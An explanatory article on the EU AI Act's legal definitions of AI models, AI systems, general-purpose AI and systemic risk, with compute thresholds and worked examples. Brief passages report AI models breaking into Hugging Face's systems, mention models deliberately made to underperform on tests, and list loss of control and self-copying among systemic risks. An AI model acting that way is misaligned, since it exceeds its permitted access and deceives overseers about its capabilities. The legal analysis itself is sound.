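# General-purpose AI models, systems and systemic risk: the legal definitions in the EU AI Act

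## How the AI Act separates AI models from AI systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are products such as a chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants or the software that steers a vehicle. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models (GPAI models). These are trained components, such as large language models, that can perform many different tasks and that other companies build into their products. A company's duties under the Act depend on whether it supplies a model, a system or both.

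An AI model turns inputs into outputs using parameters, which are numerical values learned in training rather than written by hand. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on example data, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes. The Act measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of hardware speed. For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model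 with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that a GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses a system professionally. A downstream provider builds a model, either its own or a licensed one, into a system. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on GPAI models through its AI Office. The Office has no separate legal existence, since Article 3(47) treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems.

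### Rules for uses and rules for capabilities

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. It classes other uses as high-risk, for example in recruitment or border control, and requires risk management, logging and human oversight for them. Chatbots and systems that generate synthetic media are subject to transparency requirements. The Act places no requirements on all other systems. The European Commission's FAQ cites an estimate, made when the Act was first proposed, that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into this last group.

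This method assesses how a system is used, but a GPAI model on its own has no particular use, so the Act regulates these models by capability. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most advanced models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* calls this approach a shift from reactive to proactive governance and questions whether anyone can enforce it.

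The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine GPAI providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) arranges the Act's categories as a grid, with models and systems on one axis and specific and general purposes on the other. With the duties filled in, it looks like this:

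| | Specific purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | No regime of its own; a supplier to a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give | Article 53, and Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk |
| AI system | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

Generality changes a great deal for a model and rather little for a system. The drafting history goes some way to explain this.

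### How the law came to have both terms

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose AI. It regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. This worked for a tool that scores loan applications, but it worked poorly for software with no fixed purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the term "general purpose AI system" in its text of December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's public release. The term covered systems intended by their provider to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition or translation. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 added the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

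*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, published on the OECD's AI policy site while the drafts were still changing, argued that the definitions made it hard to separate general-purpose systems from the rest. This mattered because assessing a system's risk category starts from its intended purpose. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues traced the competing terms through the Commission, Council and Parliament texts in an article in the repository of the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They concluded that a definition of "foundation model" would best be based on general-purpose capabilities, measured by standardised evaluations. They also warned against treating "generative AI" and "foundation model" as the same thing, since some generative AI does not use a foundation model.

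In the final compromise of December 2023, the negotiators dropped the term "foundation model" and adopted "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" and "GPAI system". The definition of a GPAI model rests on generality but includes no standard test for it. The heavy duties moved to GPAI models, while the older term, "GPAI system", stayed in the text with a much smaller role.

### What makes a system general-purpose

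A GPAI system must be an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The inference requirement excludes ordinary software, which only carries out rules that people wrote. An AI system may adapt after deployment, but the definition doesn't require it.

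Article 3(66) also requires the system to build on a GPAI model, so a suite of narrow models that together cover many tasks does not qualify. The system must also have "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". The Act gives no minimum number, and "capability" refers to what the system can do, whatever its provider intends. The definition ends with "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". Read strictly, this would exclude a consumer chatbot that nobody can connect to other software. Recital 100, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, treats direct use and integration as alternatives, which is the more sensible reading.

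ChatGPT in early 2023 is a simple example of the distinction. GPT-3.5 was the model, and the chatbot built around it was a GPAI system because it could draft letters, explain code and translate. OpenAI provided both. Under recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market has also placed the model on the market, and must meet the duties for both. A company therefore cannot avoid the model duties in Article 53 by selling only the finished chatbot. The recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

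A retailer might license the same model for a customer-service bot and restrict it to questions about deliveries. The model inside is still a GPAI model, and its provider must still meet the Article 53 obligations. The bot is an AI system, but as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes, a system containing a GPAI model is a GPAI system only if it can itself serve a variety of purposes. The restriction should prevent this, but if it is only a single line of instructions and customers find that the bot will also write their school essays, the wording of Article 3(66) supports calling it a GPAI system. The label makes little difference here, because the retailer must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine in either case.

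An AI agent is software that takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for instance by operating other programs. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that agents are not a separate category under the Act. An agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for GPAI models and the rules for AI systems both apply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Whether an agent is also a GPAI system depends on how wide a range of tasks it can do. An agent that can operate any program on a computer plainly is one, while an agent that only reconciles invoices probably is not.

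### Where the label counts, and who supervises

The term "general-purpose AI system" has legal effect in only a few places. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. It names GPAI systems, although the rule would cover them anyway. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of an existing system, including a GPAI system, so that the use becomes high-risk. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a triage tool for emergency patients could become a provider in this way. Article 75(2), by contrast, depends on the term. If deployers can use a GPAI system directly for a high-risk purpose and national authorities have sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules, the authorities must cooperate with the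 AI Office to evaluate it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change the definitions of the GPAI model, high-impact capabilities, systemic risk or the GPAI system in Article 3(63) to (66). Its only changes to Article 3 concern the term "safety component" and two new definitions of company sizes. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) for content-generating systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

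The rules on supervision changed more. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same provider. The new Article 75(1) gives the Office exclusive competence over these systems and over those built on a model from another company in the same undertaking, the EU term for a single economic unit such as a corporate group. National authorities still supervise AI in several fields, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

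The provision covers every AI system "based on" the provider's own GPAI model, even if the system does not serve a variety of purposes. Two delivery bots with the same functions can therefore have different supervisors. If the model's developer sells the bot, the AI Office supervises both the bot and the model. If an independent company builds the bot on a licensed model, a national authority supervises the bot and the AI Office supervises only the model. Having one regulator for both reduces the need to decide where the model ends and the system begins, but that question remains when different companies provide them.

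### Where the model ends

The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but never "AI model". Recital 97 states only that models are essential components of systems and need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. This makes clear that a bare file of parameters is a model and not a system, but it gives little guidance on how to classify the many components that developers add between the parameters and the user interface.

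Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for a definition elsewhere. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, in the way that a weather model represents the atmosphere. By 2024 it also described a model as the component that makes inferences from inputs. The EU borrowed the OECD's wording on systems for a law that allocates duties, although the OECD had stated that its definition of a system deliberately leaves liability aside.

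They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which specifies how a computer applies those parameters to an input. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. One can classify a doubtful element by asking whether it is a component of the system and whether it is made of trained parameters.

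The system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation, can drastically change a chatbot's behaviour, but it is outside the model because it contains no trained parameters. The document store in retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software looks up relevant texts and adds them to the model's input, is also outside the model. Fine-tuning adapters, however, are part of the model. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, a developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small extra set that modifies their effect. Sun and colleagues count this extra set as part of the model because it cannot do anything alone.

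Filters that screen inputs or outputs are hard to classify. A list of forbidden words is a system component, but a filter that is a small neural network has trained parameters and, under the proposal, may count as part of a model. A later passage, however, treats filters generally as system components. Another of the paper's rules probably resolves this conflict, since it treats trained parts as one model only if they work together on a single inference and cannot do so separately. A safety classifier can run alone, so it would be a second model inside the same system.

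Under this distinction, a company that writes a system prompt for a licensed model has built a system. If it trains an adapter, it has changed the model and may have become the provider of a new one. The proposal does not specify how large a change must be to create a new model, and the Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Light fine-tuning uses far less compute than this, but Sun and colleagues point out that it can still remove a model's safety behaviour.

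The proposal is easy to apply and fits recital 97, but it covers only neural networks. It also differs from commercial usage, since companies often sell a model together with its filters and system prompt and call the whole package a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering at product level. Sun and colleagues answer that a company that sells a model as part of a package still has the duties of a model provider, and should state in its documentation which parts of the package belong to the model.

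### Harm in the system, duties on the model

A more basic objection is that the Act is wrong to attach its systemic-risk duties to models. People can use a model only once someone has built a system around it, and many harms depend on how that system is built. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had licensed a language model from another company and argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at the system prompts they had modified, the safety settings and the design of the interaction. The developers have appealed. In the EU, the maker of such an app would have few duties under the AI Act beyond transparency, unless the app fell into a prohibited or high-risk category.

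The usual reply is that many systems can be built on one model, which recital 101 gives as a reason for the duties of model providers. A dangerous capability or a flaw in training passes into every product built on the model, and the makers of those products mostly cannot inspect or retrain the model. Italy's action against ChatGPT shows the difficulty of regulating the system instead. In March 2023 the data protection authority restricted the service, partly over the personal data that OpenAI had used for training. The service came back after OpenAI improved its disclosures and user rights, but the order left the problem in the model's parameters largely unresolved, and the company never made clear whether it had removed the data's influence from the model.

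The harms in the two cases had different origins, so a law that regulated only models or only systems would miss one of them. Usefully, a model provider's duties under the Act also extend in practice to parts of the system that it controls. The code of practice for GPAI providers, a voluntary means of showing compliance, lists input and output filters and staged access among the measures for reducing systemic risk. This leaves a gap for systems that the model provider does not control. A company that adds tools, memory and planning software to someone else's model may produce an agent considerably more capable than the model its developer tested. On Sun and colleagues' reading, the company has not made a new model as long as it leaves the parameters unchanged, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

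### Who settles a dispute

In July 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of the Act's rules on AI models, the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies or courts. But as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 a provider that departs from them has risked an investigation and a fine. They give criteria for when a model is general-purpose and when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, but they do not clearly define "AI model". Sun and colleagues suggest adding a definition to the guidelines, which the Commission could do without amending the Act.

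Even then, the definition would be the Commission's opinion, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A provider can challenge a fine under the GPAI rules there, and the Court may cancel, reduce or increase it. If resolving the case required the Court to decide whether a filter or an adapter was part of the model, the Commission and national courts would have to follow its ruling.

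## When a model counts as general-purpose

A company has duties under Article 53 only if its model meets the definition in Article 3(63). The Act doesn't define "AI model", so Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider places the model on the market, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

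The text covers AI models "including where" the developer trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised training, a model learns from answers already contained in the data, such as the next word in a text. "Including where" introduces an example, so a model trained on human-labelled data or with rewards can also qualify.

The two words are easy to overlook. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) lists a large amount of data and self-supervision as the first two of four conditions. The editors' note to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also omits the words when it quotes the definition. If a large amount of data and self-supervision were conditions, a developer could escape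 the Act by switching to another training method, however capable the resulting model.

Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends mainly on its generality and competence, which recital 97 identifies as the key characteristics. Most models easily meet the integration requirement, though Burden and colleagues mention a possible exception, a model that its developer cryptographically locks into one device. The clause on placing on the market treats a model offered only through an online interface like one offered for download. The definition depends on what a model can do, not how it is labelled for sale, so a broadly capable language model sold as a tool for drafting contracts is still a GPAI model.

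### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

Recital 98 gives the only number: models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data using large-scale self-supervision, count as sufficiently general and competent. Recital 99 adds that large generative models are a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

The European Commission turned these recitals into an "indicative criterion" in its non-binding guidelines of July 2025. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (written or spoken) or turn text into images or video. Text includes computer code.

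The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. It chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content on request.

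By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, a language model with one billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the line. The guidelines apply the same formula to several real models without naming them:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
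| Model D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Model F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The criterion and recital 98, on which it is based, can give different results. Model A has almost four billion parameters, well above the one billion in the recital, but falls below 10^23 FLOP. Model C has fewer than one billion parameters but exceeds 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on far more text. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider whose model is close to 10^23 FLOP may not know whether it exceeds that figure.

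A provider can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At the peak speed and 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,000 of these chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in just over two days. The criterion therefore covers many developers besides the largest laboratories.

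The draft that the Commission put to public consultation in spring 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which would have covered more models. Several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but they came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold to 10^23.

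### How the criterion works on the Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to several hypothetical models, most of them trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the required amount. In classifying the specialised models, the guidelines assume that they can do nothing else competently.

| What the model does | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission | GPAI model |
|---|---|---|
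| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, it generates images | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | No |

In the transcription, image and music examples, the wording of Article 3(63) takes precedence over the compute threshold. On a literal reading, the image upscaler does not meet the criterion anyway, because it takes a picture as its input and the criterion covers generating images from text. The result is the same either way, since upscaling is a single narrow task.

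Conversely, a model that misses the criterion is still a GPAI model if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* therefore calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The guidelines give no example of such a model, so the provider of a model like Model A, which generates text and falls only slightly short on compute, has to judge for itself whether the exception applies.

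### A protein model outside the criterion

That judgement is difficult because the Act contains no measure of "significant" or "competently", no list of tasks, and no test for when two tasks are "distinct". For example, translating a contract and translating a poem could count as one task or two, and the range of tasks attributed to a model depends on which count is used.

ESM3, a family of protein models with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, shows why the definition of a general-purpose model matters. Given part of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, ESM3 predicts the missing parts. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that its providers should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but conclude that the current rules do not require this.

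Qureshi and colleagues are concerned about biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They base these subjective ratings on the model's documentation, not experiments, and their scheme simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Anyone can download a version of the smallest ESM3 model, but the larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filters.

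The legal argument for including ESM3 starts with recital 98, since even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given structure and label a protein's function. Other software can use its output to screen or rank candidate proteins, so the model meets the integration requirement. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This is limited evidence, because a general language model can process such sequences too.

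Recital 99's examples of text, audio, images and video suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission's guidelines suggest this more strongly. ESM3 does not generate human language, and the guidelines' examples of excluded models include those trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with systemic risk below the compute threshold, but only if the model is general-purpose.

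Qureshi and colleagues appear to give the wrong training compute for the smallest version. Their figure is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the Commission's figure, but the announcement on Biohub's *ESM3* page gives just over 10^24 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter model. By the usual approximation, the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, would need about 127 trillion training tokens to reach that amount, or some 165 passes through the 771 billion tokens in the paper. A single pass would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The downloadable version may therefore miss the compute part of the criterion as well as the language part, and might not qualify even if the language requirement were removed. The argument from recital 98 still holds, because it depends on the number of parameters.

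The main disagreement is over whether a model that is general within only one field counts as general-purpose. A biochemist would probably regard predicting a structure and designing a new protein as different jobs, but one could say the same of a weather model's forecasts of rainfall, wind and the paths of storms. The Commission's treatment of weather models suggests that it expects a general-purpose model to range beyond one field. On that reading, it is consistent to exclude ESM3, however dangerous it may be, because danger is not a criterion in Article 3(63).

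Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read Article 3(63) broadly and designate ESM3, or revise the guidelines, for example by adding a test for generality within a specialised field. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues prefer combining designation with revised guidelines because this is the quickest route. Amending Article 51 would take longer, but it would deal with the risk without stretching the meaning of "general-purpose" to cover every versatile scientific model.

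### Measuring generality directly

In response to the charge of vagueness, the European Commission says that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of capabilities and tasks. It wanted a condition that the many companies affected could check easily. It has not ruled out later using benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what models can do.

Burden and colleagues propose a way to do this. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and select four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model uses written scoring rules to rate how much each question demands of each ability. The tested model's score in an area is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. The score excludes questions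 that demand more of another ability, so that poor arithmetic, for example, is not mistaken for poor comprehension.

An evaluator can then average the scores or require a pass in a certain number of areas. The study also proposes calibrating the scale against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Testing this directly becomes impractical at higher levels, since level 5 would require around 100,000 participants to find one success. Burden and colleagues suggest estimating the top of the scale from results at moderate levels.

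Which models qualify depends heavily on the pass mark, which the study leaves to the authorities. GPT-3.5 Turbo averages 2.30, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters 3.73, GPT-4o 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 5.33. The study describes 4.0 as a level that captures models that users or experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and names GPT-4o as an example, although GPT-4o scores below that level. A much smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, would pass with 4.13. The choice of averaging method matters far less, usually changing a score by less than 0.1.

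The pass marks the study discusses, all 3.0 or higher, would be much stricter than the Commission's criterion. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scores 1.61, while the guidelines put a language model of the same size at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, easily enough to meet the criterion. The test would probably not help with ESM3 either, because it first excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.

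Testing measures the properties in the definition more directly than compute does, but a provider can estimate compute while planning the training, before there is a model to test. Test scores also depend on whether the model has tools such as a calculator or web search, and they are misleading if the questions have leaked into the training data or if someone has deliberately made the model underperform. The Commission could reasonably keep compute as a first filter and use tests for disputed cases, which have to be decided on the wording of the definition.

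### Models that stay inside the company

A model may be general enough and still fall outside the rules if its developer never releases it. The exception in Article 3(63) covers research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, but it does not clearly cover a finished model that the developer's employees use every day.

The European Commission follows recital 97 and treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trains its own GPAI model and uses it to assess loan applications from EU residents would probably meet the second condition, even if no customer has access to the model. A model used only to summarise the minutes of internal meetings would probably meet neither condition.

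AI companies' use of unreleased models for their own research is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role. Starting from this incident, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

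In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to internal deployment. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. For GPAI models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

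These provisions make the Act difficult to apply to a model that a laboratory uses only for experiments. The case for coverage is stronger if the model also writes code for a commercial product, because the company may then depend on it to provide that product. Recital 97 supports covering the most capable models, since its exemption for internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, and the guidelines do not explain when internal research becomes "essential" to a product.

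The Commission defines a model's lifecycle broadly, which partly closes the gap for unreleased models. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires most of its general abilities, and everything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. If a company releases one version and keeps a more capable version from the same run for its staff, the internal version therefore counts as already on the market. The rule does not cover a model from a new run if the company has released nothing from that run.

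### When a modified model has a new provider

The lifecycle rule applies only to the original provider and those working on its behalf. If another company modifies a GPAI model, the European Commission considers that company a provider only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

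Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is one third of this, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A company that continues to train all the parameters would need more than 5 trillion additional tokens to exceed it. If the company adapts the model to legal work with 10 billion tokens, it uses about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have treated modifiers of large and small models differently.

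If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses one third of 10^23 FLOP instead, or one third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 2.4 × 10^23 to about 3.3 × 10^22, or roughly 700 billion tokens. A modifier can therefore become a provider with about one seventh of the compute because the original developer did not disclose how much it used.

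A company whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, so does the modified model, and the company must fulfil the duties in Article 55 and notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the change is significant, so a smaller modification could also count, such as light fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour. However, the Commission presents the one-third figure in its FAQ as if it were a firm boundary. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change instead. This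 would require more testing than a compute estimate, but it could identify modifications that use little compute and have large effects.

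## What the Act means by systemic risk

A GPAI provider must meet the heavier duties in Article 55 only if its model is classified as having systemic risk. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models, and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives two ways for a model to qualify. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities according to technical tools such as benchmarks, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a).

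High-impact capabilities are therefore defined relative to the most advanced models. The Act doesn't name those models or say how many there are, and a model that matches them today may not do so next year. The Act also doesn't say whether a model must match them in every field. One could argue either way about whether a model qualifies if it finds software flaws as well as the leading models do but is much worse at everything else.

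### The elements of the definition

A risk must meet three conditions under Article 3(65):

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

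The words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that the Commission does not have to wait for harm to occur. If a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids, and weaker models cannot, the risk would probably meet all three conditions, since every product built on the model could pass the ability on. The risk that a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy would meet none of them.

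Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the recital in full. The examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. According to the recital, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend partly on its autonomy, its access to tools and whether its safeguards can be removed.

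Some of these examples fit the definition poorly. Language models could write false content long before the current generation, so this risk may not be specific to the most advanced ones.

### How the Commission designates a model

Designation under Article 51(1)(b) is meant for GPAI models that the compute presumption does not cover. The Commission can start the process itself or act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, since the European Commission's *Article 52* page states only that it "may designate" the model. The Commission can also designate a model with systemic risk if it learns that the provider has failed to notify it.

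Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Annex XIII* page, lists seven criteria. A hypothetical language model that a company sells as a programming agent illustrates how they work. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under half the threshold.

| Annex XIII criterion | The imagined model |
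|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 40 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or estimates of training cost, time or energy | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type | Text and code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and tools | Equals the leading models at finding and exploiting software flaws; works for hours unaided and can run other programs |
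| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | 12,000 registered business users |
| (g) Number of registered end users | 300,000 |

The Commission could designate this model. The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment, so strong results under (e) and (f) could outweigh the modest compute. Passing 10,000 business users does not by itself put a model in the class, because the presumption in (f) covers only the model's impact on the market. The annex sets no equivalent figure for end users. Companies that download an open model without registering may not count towards the 10,000, since the figure refers to registered users.

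If the same model had 12,000 business customers but only mediocre test results, the case for designating it would be much weaker, because Article 3(65) requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which this version lacks. A designation based on customer numbers alone would therefore be open to challenge, although there is some support for it. Point (b) accepts an equivalent "impact" as an alternative to equivalent capabilities, and recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also describes designation as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced models.

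As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the scientific panel has a chair and vice-chair, and that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents. He also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission could designate a model that its provider has not declared, but only if the Commission or the panel can find out enough about the model.

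### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Article 51(1) appears to make high-impact capabilities enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, because a model has to meet only one of the two conditions and point (a), which covers capabilities, doesn't mention risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) reject this reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that it would classify a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards as systemically risky even if the model posed no such risk. They conclude that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65).

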